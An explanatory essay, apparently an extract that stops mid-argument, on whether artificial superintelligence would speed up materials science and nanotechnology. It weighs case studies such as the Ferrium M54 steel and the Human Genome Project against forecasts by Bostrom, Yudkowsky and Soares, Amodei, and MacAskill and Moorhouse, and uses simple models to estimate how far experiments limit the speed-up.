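# Would artificial superintelligence bring rapid advances in materials science and nanotechnology, and what would happen to experimental data?

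## What is being claimed, and how a new material comes into use

Artificial superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work. Many people who forecast its effects expect it to change the physical world soon after it arrives, often citing new materials and molecular-scale machines as examples. People or robots would still have to make and test these products, and faster thinking does not speed up physical steps such as heating steel in a furnace. People who agree that superintelligence is possible disagree about how much this physical work would limit it.

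The disagreement is about whether superintelligence would quickly advance materials science and nanotechnology, and what would happen to the production of empirical data, the measurements of real matter on which both fields rest. Every field has a data regime, meaning which data are plentiful or scarce, what they cost, who chooses them and who holds them. An answer to the question about speed would also answer much of the question about data, because a system that could calculate what laboratories now measure might leave many of them idle, while one that could not would need far more laboratories than exist today.

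### What the words cover

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity. Most later writers follow this definition. He excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not single intellects, though they can do things no individual can. The definition specifies the quality of the thinking, but not how many copies run, how fast they run, or whether they have laboratories, robots or money. Forecasters who use the same word can therefore assume very different physical resources, which accounts for some of their disagreement about how quickly advances would come.

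Materials science studies how a substance's composition and processing determine its internal structure, and how that structure determines its properties. Processing matters as much as composition. The same steel can be soft or hard depending on how it is heated and how quickly it cools.

"Nanotechnology" is a more troublesome word because it has two very different meanings. In ordinary scientific use it covers work on structures between roughly 1 and 100 nanometres across (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). The engineer K. Eric Drexler, who made the word famous in the 1980s, meant something much more specific. The Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward*, a text from his circle, promised "new molecular machines, of gears and shafts and bearings". According to a book review on the website Fourmilab, a 1974 Japanese paper had already used the word in an entirely different sense.

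Drexler's idea is now called atomically precise manufacturing, or molecular manufacturing. It means making useful quantities of products in which every atom has a planned position. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015), he described a system that takes in cheap, simple molecules and uses arrays of nanoscale devices to guide them into place while they are reactive. Forming or breaking chemical bonds by mechanically moving molecules is called mechanosynthesis. One of Drexler's proposed specifications is to assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours).

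Nanotechnology in the ordinary sense includes carbon nanotubes, DNA origami (strands of DNA that fold themselves into designed shapes) and the scanning tunnelling microscope, which can push single atoms around on a surface. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker that reviewed the field, does not count any of these as atomically precise manufacturing, because none lets a user program the production of large objects. It also found no scientific consensus on whether atomically precise manufacturing is feasible. Funding has gone to nanotechnology in the ordinary sense. The 2015 US federal budget provided more than $1.5 billion for the National Nanotechnology Initiative. At the time, Open Philanthropy could find no focused research effort towards atomically precise manufacturing.

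Disputes go wrong when people switch between the meanings of "nanotechnology". A nanotube composite in a tennis racket is no evidence that molecular factories are coming, and decades of modest nanomaterials are not much evidence against them either, because little of that work was aimed at building them. The distinction also matters for the claim about superintelligence. A better alloy or battery material extends something that industry already does, while molecular manufacturing needs a kind of machinery that nobody has built. A superintelligence might develop the alloy in a year and make very slow progress on the machinery.

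### From an idea to an aircraft part

The steel Ferrium M54 shows how long a new material can take to come into use, and why. The American firm QuesTek designed this very strong, tough steel by computer for the US Navy. It was eventually used in the hook shank of the T-45 training jet, the arm holding the hook that catches a cable when the jet lands on a carrier. *Materials Innovation Case Study*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the steel from January 2007 to December 2015 and records what sped up or delayed each stage.

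The first stage in developing the steel M54 was calculation. The Navy had asked for a cheaper landing-gear steel, which the winning firm was to design by modelling and confirm on a few small test pieces. QuesTek submitted its proposal in January 2007, listed the properties the steel needed, computed compositions that might have them, and had chosen M54 by October. Apart from waiting for a contract, it spent those months thinking through the design.

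The design work relied heavily on earlier measurements, though. QuesTek's models drew on extensive databases of material parameters, as CINDAS (2017), a publisher of such data, explains, and NIST names the firm's own private databases, along with its modelling skill, as a cause of the speed. According to a timeline by QuesTek's co-founder Greg Olson, this kind of design began to use density functional theory (DFT), the standard approximate method for computing the properties of molecules and solids from quantum mechanics, only in the 2000s. A superintelligence asked for a new steel would have a lot of existing data to work from if the owners gave it access, but it would have much less for an unfamiliar class of material.

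The next stages are synthesis, which is making a material or molecule in the laboratory, and characterisation, which is measuring its structure, composition and properties. QuesTek began melting small batches in September 2007, shortly before the design stage ended, and measured how structure and strength changed with processing. This work takes time because researchers have to wait for the metal to melt, cool and respond to heat treatment. QuesTek owned the equipment, so it didn't also have to wait to use someone else's.

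If a sample misses its target, the designers change the recipe or the heat treatment and try again. These experiments are serial, meaning each depends on the result of the last. Better thinking can save a lot of waiting at this step. Slides by Grabowski (2014) apparently show five rounds of design for Ferrium S53, an earlier QuesTek steel, and one for M54. This is a weak comparison because both steels came from one firm, and M54's designers had already learned from S53. Still, it suggests that what designers learn from earlier experiments can reduce the number of rounds they need later.

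Scale-up, the move from a laboratory sample to reliable production in quantity, involved other companies. A large ingot solidifies more slowly than a small one, and its elements can separate as it does, so a recipe that works in the laboratory may fail in the mill. QuesTek used models to plan for this, then needed a 1,500-pound batch from an outside producer, Metalwerks, which had to schedule the job around its other orders. NIST counts that wait as a delay, and it had nothing to do with the physics of steel. Later the Latrobe Specialty Metals Company melted three batches of 12 tons each.

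Machining the steel into parts produced a smaller surprise. Engineers had studied how to machine M54 using a softened version with a hardness of 40 on the Rockwell C scale. The finished parts had a hardness of 54 and thin walls that vibrated under the tool, and the toolmaker had no experience with the alloy. This delay is hard to classify, because the problem appeared during physical work, but a more careful planner might have tested the harder steel from the start.

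In qualification, a manufacturer proves to the authorities that the material will perform every time. Aircraft designers rely on a handbook of minimum strengths that the US aviation regulator, the Defense Department and NASA all accept. Its strictest figure, the A-basis value, is a strength that at least 99 per cent of the material should exceed. Because batches differ, establishing this value usually requires data from ten full-scale production batches. QuesTek predicted the minimum values by combining measurements from three batches with simulated variation in chemistry and heat treatment. ASM International, a society of materials engineers, reports that the firm had done the same for S53.

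The prediction gave the steel a head start by helping to persuade the Navy to pay for three hook shanks and test them on a rig before the steel had handbook approval, according to Gear Technology's *QuesTek Gets Second Alloy Approved for Aerospace Applications* (2014). The approval came around the turn of 2014, and NIST still lists the time needed to develop the handbook data among the delays. The rig tests also took time. Prototypes lasted more than twice as long as parts made of the old steel, so at the same rate of loading they took more than twice as long to wear out.

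Institutions account for much of the rest. A federal small-business programme paid for the work in phases, and QuesTek had to win funding for each phase before going on. The same programme let the Navy buy from QuesTek without an open competition, which saved time. An order for 40 hook shanks followed in September 2014, around the time the part first flew, and the first production set was complete in December 2015. QuesTek counts under seven years from the first design to a demonstration in flight. Either count is shorter than the 20 years or so that Gear Technology gives as typical for an advanced material.

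Design took about ten of NIST's 108 months. A machine that finished the design in an afternoon and changed nothing else would still have delivered the hook shanks in 2015. Fast design therefore does not guarantee fast technology, but these figures do not predict how long development would take with superintelligence. Thinking also helped in the later stages, where it reduced the number of trials and let testing begin early. Many of the delays were queues and funding gaps, which a rich enough developer with its own furnaces could avoid. NIST's dates do not separate furnace time from time spent in queues, so they cannot show how short the process could become if only the physical waiting remained. The project was also a success in one of the best-measured families of materials, and a less familiar material would need more trials. The part was flight-critical, so it needed more proof than a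 less dangerous product would.

### Where the claim came from

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that would easily outdo even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. He reasoned that this work includes designing machines, so such a machine could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile. *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, quotes the passage at length. Good's premise is about design, and the M54 case gives some reason to ask whether the rest of technology advances as quickly as design.

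Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) described the technology that later forecasts would link to Good's machine. Tiny "assemblers" would bond atoms into stable patterns and could "build almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist". Drexler was trying to find the limits of what could be made if the manufacturing systems of the day were used to build new ones, which would build others in turn, and so on. As he later pointed out to Open Philanthropy, the book also said that assemblers could not build everything that could exist, and it used a looser standard of proof than his technical treatise, *Nanosystems*. This kind of argument addresses what might eventually be built, but gives little idea of how long it would take.

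Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, combined the two ideas and added that the first superintelligence would probably be quick to develop "any technology that we can currently foresee". His first example was mature molecular manufacturing, for which he cited *Engines of Creation*. He expected it to lead to very powerful computers, self-reproducing space probes and an end to ageing. He reasoned that a superintelligence would do research better than any human, and possibly better than all humans together. The paper, which he called a "cartoonish sketch", does not discuss how long the experiments would take.

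In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that machine superintelligences could probably think at least 10,000 times faster than people. At that rate, a machine could do more than eleven years of human thinking during a ten-hour furnace run. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that it would spend some of its time waiting for physical tests. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to reach technologies such as molecular nanotechnology "a year or two" into the process.

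*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, quotes Cotra's forecast and examines two steps in the reasoning behind it. Epoch AI finds it quite plausible that automated AI research would soon leave human experts far behind. It questions whether a great many brilliant workers would then produce a finished technology in a couple of years, because almost nobody has worked out how hard the particular technologies are. Epoch AI wants researchers to choose one technology, state how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what physical equipment they control, and then estimate how long it would take. It could name only one public attempt, Damon Binder's study of solar power built by abundant robot labour, which found that the system could double in a matter of weeks. It named none for molecular nanotechnology, so the forecast of "a year or two" still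 rests more on the workers' abilities than on an analysis of how hard the technology is to develop.

There are three views of that work. Yudkowsky and Soares think reasoning can replace most experiments. They argue in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* that a good enough reasoner would find many answers in existing data and devise faster tests for the rest. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect research to speed up greatly, but within limits. Others think experiments determine how fast the work can go, because the facts a designer needs about a new material are not available until someone has made and measured it.

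## The view that thought can replace most experiments

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares begin by conceding that a civilisation thinking a thousand times faster than ours would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. They compare the problem to a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours spent riding a horse to the shop and back and one hour spent choosing groceries. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travelling to 12 minutes, but choosing the groceries still takes an hour. The trip therefore takes 72 minutes, which is only two and a half times as fast as before.

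The shopping comparison treats the hour in the shop as fixed, and Yudkowsky and Soares think this misleads people. How long an experiment takes depends partly on physics and partly on which experiment someone chose to run, and a better thinker can choose a different one. A superintelligence would have good reason to, because at the speed Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, it would have years to think during even a ten-hour furnace run. They expect it to spend that time looking for a way round the test. Waiting for data would still slow it down, but much less than the comparison suggests.

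They take the same view of molecular machines. In the nanotechnology pages of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they describe the engineering as "mostly like a cognitive challenge". They know that molecular machines can exist because living cells contain them, and they doubt that the testing phase has to be very long. They present this as their best guess and give no figure.

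### Six ways round a slow experiment

The supplement lists six ways thinking can save experimental time. Its examples come mostly from biology and robotics, but each method has a plausible counterpart in materials science.

The most direct way to replace an experiment is to find the answer in earlier observations. Someone who wants an alloy that resists seawater might find it in decades of corrosion records collected for other purposes. QuesTek did something similar when it predicted M54's minimum strength from fewer production batches than usual. Reusing old data works only if somebody measured the right thing and recorded enough detail. A record that leaves out how the metal cooled may be useless, however carefully anyone reads it.

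A second way is to find a faster test that is about as reliable. Turbine blades, for example, stretch very slowly under load (creep). Instead of testing the metal for ten years, engineers can test it at a higher temperature for a few weeks and calculate how it would behave in service. The calculation will be wrong if a different process causes the stretching at the higher temperature. A good enough theory might rule that out, but otherwise engineers need some long tests to check the short ones.

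Many quick, unreliable tests can also replace a slow, reliable one. Researchers can deposit a thin film whose composition changes gradually from one edge to the other, then take rough readings of hundreds of compositions at once. If the errors are independent, averaging 100 readings of the same composition makes the random error ten times smaller. But averaging does not reduce an error that all the readings share. For example, an alloy may behave differently as a thin film than as a thick bar, and taking more readings of the film will not reveal the difference.

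Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest running several tests together and accepting data that are harder to interpret, because a fast thinker could untangle them with little effort. Metallurgists already do a simple version of this when they heat a steel bar, spray water on one end so that each point along the bar cools at a different rate, and then measure the hardness along its length. This lets them test many cooling rates with one bar. A superintelligence could presumably vary the composition, heating and load at the same time and still work out the effect of each.

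As an example of faster instruments, they imagine ordering a single bacterium that can make a whole set of drugs, instead of ordering the drugs one by one. A materials developer might similarly build a chip with its own heater and thermometer that heat-treats a speck of metal in a fraction of a second. Somebody would first have to build the chip and check it against slower equipment, and its results would not cover the slow cooling of a 12-ton melt.

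Finally, a designer can skip the test and build something that works whichever answer is right. If nobody knows which of two kinds of corrosion will attack a pipe, the designer can protect it against both, though the pipe will cost more. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest covering the ten best guesses, which helps only if one of them is right.

Only rereading old data and building for every case can eliminate an experiment. The other methods replace slow experiments with quicker or more informative ones, so a superintelligence that relied on them would need a very good laboratory and might well take more measurements than people do now. This is compatible with the forecast, which requires only that the waiting be short. Serial experiments are harder to speed up, because each depends on the result of the one before. A developer could run every possible next experiment in advance, but with ten options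 at each of three stages, this would mean up to 1,000 experiments at the last stage alone.

### Einstein and the data he already had

Yudkowsky and Soares cite general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as evidence that a good reasoner needs few experiments. During the eclipse of May 1919, astronomers tested its prediction that the Sun bends starlight, after what the supplement counts as an eight-year wait. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the wait delayed no real progress, because careful thinkers could already tell that the theory was right. Mercury's orbit slowly turns, and Einstein's theory explained the roughly 43 arcseconds of turning per century that Newton's theory could not (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Scientists treated this as weaker evidence than a successful new prediction because the data were older than the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares think people need to discount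 older data only because they are prone to hindsight bias and to bending theories to fit.

Michigan State University's *Gravitation bending of light* dates Einstein's first calculation of the bending to 1911 and the finished theory to November 1915, so only three and a half years passed between the finished theory and the measurement. The 1911 figure was half the correct value, and a German expedition planned for 1914 would have compared its measurements with it, according to Physics Today's *Albert Einstein to George Ellery Hale*. Einstein corrected the error by reasoning, before anyone had measured the effect. This is better evidence for the power of thought than the example Yudkowsky and Soares chose. It is also a warning, since anyone who had built something on Einstein's best reasoning in 1912 would have used the wrong figure.

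In 1912 the Berlin astronomer Erwin Freundlich asked for copies of photographs from earlier eclipses, hoping that they already showed the bending of starlight. According to Lick Observatory, which supplied them, the photographs were not good enough to test the theory. The old observations of Mercury could test it because of how astronomers had made them.

Much of the remaining delay had little to do with science. Russia interned Freundlich when war broke out in 1914, clouds spoiled the view for other teams, and the Lick astronomers could not get their equipment back in time for an eclipse in 1918, according to the *Introduction to Volume 9* of The Collected Papers of Albert Einstein. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the 1919 measurements "accorded precisely" with the theory. However, the historians Earman and Glymour (1980) found in *Relativity and Eclipses* that the British results conflicted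 and supported Einstein only if one ignored many of the measurements. Even then, the measured bending of light was significantly larger than he had predicted. If they are right, Mercury's orbit was the better evidence at the time, which helps the argument about old data.

Einstein shows that a great thinker can need few new experiments, but he relied on many old observations. Astronomers had to track Mercury very precisely for a long time to detect the small discrepancy in its orbit. Gravity is also an unusually favourable subject because one compact law covers planets, starlight and clocks, so a correct result for Mercury is strong evidence about the rest. The strength of a steel, by contrast, depends on its impurities, its grain structure and how it cooled, so predicting it correctly for one steel gives much less assurance about another.

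Yudkowsky and Soares draw another lesson from satellite navigation. General relativity implies that clocks in orbit run fast, and they say that the first GPS satellites carried two clocks, one corrected for this and one not, so that the system would work either way. The physicist Neil Ashby describes a slightly different arrangement in *Relativistic Effects on Satellite Clocks*. The test satellite NTS-2, launched in June 1977, had a correction that engineers could switch on. They left it off for about 20 days and measured the clock, which ran fast by 442.5 parts in a trillion where the theory predicted 446.5, and then switched it on. The American Institute of Physics's *Article spotlight* (2026) reports that some people had doubted the effect was real, but Kaiser (2026), in *Secret Clocks*, found few such doubters in the arguments that followed.

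The switch saved the engineers from having to settle the question before launch. They still did the experiment, but in orbit, where it was easy. Ashby adds that some later satellites carry rubidium clocks, whose frequency can jump unpredictably during launch, so operators measure each one in orbit and correct it individually. Relativity is well established, but it does not tell them how launch changed a particular clock. Theory is limited in the same way when it comes to the properties of a particular batch of metal.

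### The genome and the space probes

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with the aim of reading the three billion letters of human DNA. Planners told the US Congress that it would cost about $3 billion and finish by the end of 2005. *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (National Human Genome Research Institute, 2003) reports that it finished two and a half years early and cost $2.7 billion. Yudkowsky and Soares say that most of the mapping happened in the last two years, with improved methods and equipment. They see this as an example of how intelligent people speed up a project by continually working on whatever is slowing them down.

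Sequencing became faster and cheaper during the Human Genome Project. *U.S. Human Genome Project Research Goals*, from the Human Genome Project Information Archive, records a target of 500 million letters a year at under 25 cents each. By November 2002 the project could sequence more than 1,400 million a year at under 9 cents each. The laboratories found the sequence by taking an enormous number of readings rather than by reasoning alone. They could expand the work rapidly because 20 sequencing centres could read different stretches of DNA at the same time without waiting for each other's results. Experiments on a new alloy often cannot be divided up like this.

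In 2003 the Human Genome Project left almost 400 gaps in the gene-containing regions that no existing method could read reliably. Stephens (2022), in *First complete, gapless sequence of a human genome reveals hidden regions*, reports that about 8 per cent of the genome stayed hidden for over 20 years after the first draft. Reading it took two new technologies, one of which can handle up to a million letters at a time, according to NHGRI. Researchers had the other 92 per cent and two decades to think about it, but they could not work out the missing letters by thought alone. A superintelligence might have shortened those decades considerably, since inventing a sequencing machine is partly intellectual work, but it would still have had to build and run the machine. The genome is therefore good evidence that better instruments help, but it does not show that fewer experiments are needed.

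Space probes come closer to supporting Yudkowsky and Soares's view. Programmers can test cheaply, so they write something that half works and fix it. Launching a probe is very expensive, so engineers think for years beforehand, fit as many experiments as they can into one craft and include general equipment they can redirect from Earth. People evidently substitute thought for tests when tests cost enough. For example, both of NASA's 1976 Viking landers worked, although the models of the Martian atmosphere given to their designers differed by as much as a factor of 1,000, according to the engineer Gentry Lee in NASA's *Secrets of the Mars Rovers* (2023).

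The same engineers have also seen this approach fail. NASA's InSight lander carried a heat probe meant to burrow three to five metres into Mars. Engineers had tested it in many kinds of imitation Martian soil, but none was remotely like the real soil. In a year of attempts, the probe never got deeper than half a metre. Lee's colleague Rob Manning describes large parachutes ripping apart in tests at nearly twice the speed of sound. The team then realised that the parachutes on several successful missions had been much closer to failing than anyone had thought. To allow for what they do not know, Manning's engineers overdesign by 20 to 50 per cent where they can, which adds weight and takes up space.

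Yudkowsky himself uses probes to make nearly the opposite point. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, an essay from May 2026, he discusses Mars Observer, an $813 million craft that NASA lost three days before it was due to enter orbit. A valve had probably leaked fuel vapour during the craft's eleven months in space, causing an explosion when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics, had experience of earlier probes and had thought very hard about what could go wrong. The essay is about controlling superintelligence, which Yudkowsky thinks people must get right the first time. In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler says the book draws the same comparison.

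The two uses of the example are compatible if a superintelligence would foresee problems that NASA missed. It might well have thought of the leaking valve. The Martian soil is a harder case because nobody had dug there, so a better thinker could at most have prepared for a wider range of soils. Materials researchers have a big advantage over NASA because a ruined sample usually costs little. They can fail many times, so thinking is useful to them even if it only makes failures less frequent.

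### A billion years to think

In a thought experiment from online arguments about nanotechnology, 10,000 of the cleverest scientists and engineers are immortal, have perfect memories and can spend a billion years working out how to build molecular machines. They can run simulations totalling up to 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations (about 30,000 years of work for a computer that does a billion billion a second), but can do almost no experiments. Its proposer put the group's chance of success at perhaps 40 per cent, and expected a superintelligence to be more capable still.

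An engineer whose company is trying to build such machines replied that the team would certainly fail if it ran no experiments. The engineer offered another thought experiment, in which someone holds up some fingers behind their back and the same team has a billion years to settle on one guess of how many. The extra time would not help, because the team cannot work out the number from anything it knows.

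Yudkowsky had already accepted that principle in his 2008 story *That Alien Message*. Each yes-or-no observation can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, and data unconnected with a quantity provide no information about it. He argued that people fall far short of this limit. Twenty perfectly informative yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one possibility in a million. He imagined a superintelligence considering general relativity as a hypothesis after seeing three video frames of a falling apple.

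The pseudonymous physicist titotal, in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity*, replies that most data are far less informative. The gravitational pull between two apples is billions of times weaker than the push of a light breeze, so more video of apples would not help. To measure the pull between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish had to build special apparatus around a 160-kilogram ball and shield it from the air. titotal agrees that an AI could derive the laws of physics from such experiments far faster than people did, but it would still need the experiments.

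The finger example is too strong an analogy for materials science. Existing data on thousands of substances help predict how a new one will behave, because the same electrons and nuclei are involved, so the team would start with much more than a blind guess. The proposer also thought that a similar team with the books of 1900 could probably have designed aeroplanes and rockets. The engineer called this hindsight, since it picks inventions we know work. The engineer's better argument is that some published results are wrong, and without a laboratory the team might have no way of telling which. It could invent many models of how molecules react that fit those results, errors included. Simulation would not settle this unless the team already knew where its simulations were reliable.

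Another problem is that the team gets ten trillion person-years to think. A million human-level minds running at 10,000 times human speed would need 1,000 years to match that. So even if the team would succeed, a superintelligence might not do so soon unless it thought much better than the team as well as faster.

Yudkowsky and Soares allow a modest number of well-chosen experiments, which the thought experiment forbids, and these could make an enormous difference. Suppose a design depends on 20 independent yes-or-no facts that the team cannot deduce. Without experiments, a machine that worked in every case would have to cope with about a million combinations. Twenty week-long experiments would establish the facts, and a laboratory could run them all in the same week if none depended on another. If each experiment made sense only after the previous one, they would take 20 weeks, and a faster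 mind would spend most of that time waiting.

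## The view that research speeds up greatly but within limits

A fast AI that spends most of a 20-week programme waiting may still finish it years before people would have. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects much of science to go this way. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he argues that superior intelligence would not transform the world in seconds or days, because building hardware and running biological experiments take time. He finds it equally implausible that a large group of very clever researchers would add little.

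The AI he has in mind is somewhat weaker than superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and thinks 10 to 100 times faster than a person. Millions of copies run at once, and they can direct laboratory equipment or people through a computer.

### When being smarter stops helping

Economists ask how much one more worker or machine adds to output when everything else stays the same. In Amodei's example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from another pilot. He proposes asking the same question about intelligence, and calls the answer the "marginal returns to intelligence". These returns depend on what else a task needs, and he lists five things that could limit a very intelligent system.

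One limit is the speed of the outside world, which Amodei says applies to materials science as well as to cells, animals and computer hardware. Many experiments also have to be done in sequence, so a big project may have a minimum duration that extra intelligence cannot reduce. Missing data are another limit. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and a superintelligence might help mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

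Some systems are also chaotic, so small errors in measuring their starting state grow exponentially, and even an enormous increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly. This probably matters less for materials than for the weather, because an engineer usually needs to know how strong a steel is, not the exact path of every crack. Amodei's other two limits are the laws of physics and the need for an AI to respect people's laws, habits and safety.

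Amodei expects all of these limits except the laws of physics to loosen with time. An AI might have to wait for animal tests at first, then develop a test on cells that replaces them. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise say that a better thinker can choose a different experiment, but they disagree with Amodei about how much waiting would be left.

His best-known estimate is that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He reasons that roughly one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. His main example is the gene-editing method CRISPR. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system it comes from, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei takes delays like this as a sign of a shortage of insight. He also thinks that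 most of these discoveries are independent of one another, so researchers could pursue many at once.

He is very sceptical that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one year, because too many animal experiments and new instruments would have to work first time. But he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, which is at least as fast on average. So he mainly doubts that the progress could start quickly. He thinks experiments involve an unavoidable delay, after which a great deal of work might go on in parallel.

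Amodei gives no comparable figure for materials science, but some of his reasoning applies there too. Chemists had known about magnesium diboride since the 1950s, but physicists discovered only in 2001 that it loses all electrical resistance at 39 degrees above absolute zero. A laboratory with a sample and a good refrigerator could have found this decades earlier. An AI that picked the right compound to test would have saved those decades, though it would still have needed the test.

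### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that technology as a whole is more likely than not to make a century of progress in a decade. Their paper for Forethought starts by comparing the growth of human and AI research effort. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. The computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, and AI can do about ten times as much work with the same computing power as it could the year before. At those rates, AI research effort would grow 25-fold a year once AI matched human researchers.

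Progress grows more slowly than research effort, because ideas get harder to find as a field advances and researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over those ten years. In their conservative scenario, effort grows fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold over the decade. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for physical experiments and equipment, and the conservative scenario still exceeds it by a factor of 1,000.

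That margin is an average across technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the century of progress could come from mathematics, computer science and other fields that need few experiments, even if particle physics made no progress. Their forecast could therefore come true even if new alloys were developed at about today's pace. They expect faster progress than that in materials science, which they list among the fields where good simulations could often replace physical experiments. They also expect researchers to plan the remaining experiments with extreme care, putting the equivalent of millions of years of human work into them if necessary, and eventually to have robots run many more experiments.

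Cotra's forecast of molecular nanotechnology within a year or two of superhuman AI research is much bolder. She told Rob Wiblin, in an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that there is a pretty good chance of something like 10,000 years of progress by 2050, a change as large as the one since people lived by hunting and gathering. She described the view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rather than her own, as the most extreme. Her forecast is faster than Amodei's partly because she counts on AIs developing more powerful successors. Amodei expects this too, but he thinks it will matter less than people imagine because things other than intelligence will limit progress.

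### The arithmetic of one project

Some simple arithmetic shows what these forecasts require. Suppose that a project consists of *T*<sub>c</sub> years of thinking and *T*<sub>e</sub> years of experiments, and that the two do not overlap. AI makes the thinking *s* times faster, divides the number of experiments by *r* and makes each one *v* times faster. The project then takes

*T* = *T*<sub>c</sub>/*s* + *T*<sub>e</sub>/(*r* × *v*).

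Take a project that would occupy people for ten years, six of them thinking and four experimenting.

| Speed-up of thought (*s*) | Cut in experiments (*r*) | Speed-up of each (*v*) | Project time | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 years | 1 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1 | 4 years | 2.5 |
| Unlimited | 5 | 1 | 10 months | 12.5 |
| Unlimited | 5 | 4 | 10 weeks | 50 |
| 100 | 5 | 4 | 14 weeks | 38 |
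| 10 | 5 | 4 | 10 months | 12.5 |

Infinitely fast thought removes the six years of thinking but leaves the four years of experiments, making the project only 2.5 times faster. If the project also needs a fifth as many experiments, and each takes a quarter of the time, the laboratory work shrinks to about ten weeks and the whole project becomes 50 times faster. Thinking speed then matters again, because at ten times human speed, the bottom of Amodei's range, the thinking alone takes seven months.

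By this measure, Amodei's tenfold pace requires only modest gains. If thinking takes negligible time, *r* × *v* has to reach only 4, which researchers could achieve by halving both the number of experiments and the length of each. A hundredfold pace would need 40. For Cotra's forecast, suppose that people working without AI would need 50 years to develop molecular manufacturing, with the same split between thinking and experiments. Finishing in two years would then require an *r* × *v* of 10, and finishing in one would require 20. The 50 years is only an illustration. If the true figure were 500, both requirements would be ten times higher.

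The speedup also depends on how time is split between thinking and experiments, and six years of thinking to four of experiments may overstate the share spent thinking. Design took about ten of the 108 months in NIST's history of the M54 steel, so instant design alone would have sped up that project by only about 10 per cent. A better thinker also chooses better experiments, so *r* should rise with the quality of the thinking, but making the same thinker faster might not raise it much.

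### Objections from both sides

Some of Amodei's readers think he takes the limits too seriously. They ask how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid most of the obstacles on his list. The question is fair, since nobody knows a maximum for *r* or *v*.

A single slow step can greatly reduce the speed-up, though. Suppose one of the four years of experiments is a test that nobody can skip or shorten. With *r* at 5 and *v* at 4, the other three years shrink to eight weeks, but the project still takes about 14 months and the speed-up falls from 50 to less than 9. The speed-up could never exceed 10, however high *r* and *v* went. The critics are therefore right only if there is a way round every long step. They may be right in the end, and Amodei partly agrees with them, but inventing a faster test and checking it against the slow one also takes time.

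The economist Tyler Cowen expects slower progress than Amodei does. In Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*, he agrees with much of Amodei's essay but thinks human imperfections, institutions and laws will limit progress more than Amodei expects. He gives no figures. As an illustration, if the ten-year project also needed two years of approvals and funding decisions that AI could not shorten, AI would cut the total from twelve years to a little over two, a speedup of only about 5.5 times.

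In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) raise a similar doubt. They say rapid AI progress might bring forward large-scale atom-by-atom manufacturing by years or decades. But they warn that even AI systems better than people at everything might not speed up technology much, because experiments, regulation and supply chains for specialised materials take time.

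Amodei responds to worries about regulation by arguing that approval is faster when a product works very well. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks two would have been enough. Most drug trials are slow, he argues, because most new drugs barely work and only a huge study can detect the benefit. This is less reassuring for aircraft materials, because even if a new alloy is much stronger on average, its manufacturer still has to test many batches to show that the weakest are safe. But a company that uses a new material inside its own machines may not need anyone's approval, so Cowen's objection applies most to products that could injure the public.

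### Can thought stand in for experiments?

The project formula leaves *r* and *v* to guesswork. Economists have a more general way of describing two inputs that partly replace each other, called a production function with constant elasticity of substitution. The elasticity, σ, measures how easily one input can stand in for the other. Let *C* be the amount of thinking and *E* the amount of experimental work, both equal to 1 today. If they have equal weight, research output is

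*Y* = (½*C*<sup>ρ</sup> + ½*E*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the thinking term shrinks towards zero as *C* grows and output approaches a ceiling of 2<sup>σ/(1−σ)</sup> times *E*. The ceiling is twice today's output for an elasticity of 0.5, 16 times for 0.8 and 512 times for 0.9, and there is no ceiling at 1. Output can approach the ceiling slowly, so even 10,000 times as much thinking raises output only about 11-fold with an elasticity of 0.8. The ceiling rises in proportion to experimental work, so ten times as much would lift it from 16 to 160 times today's output at that elasticity.

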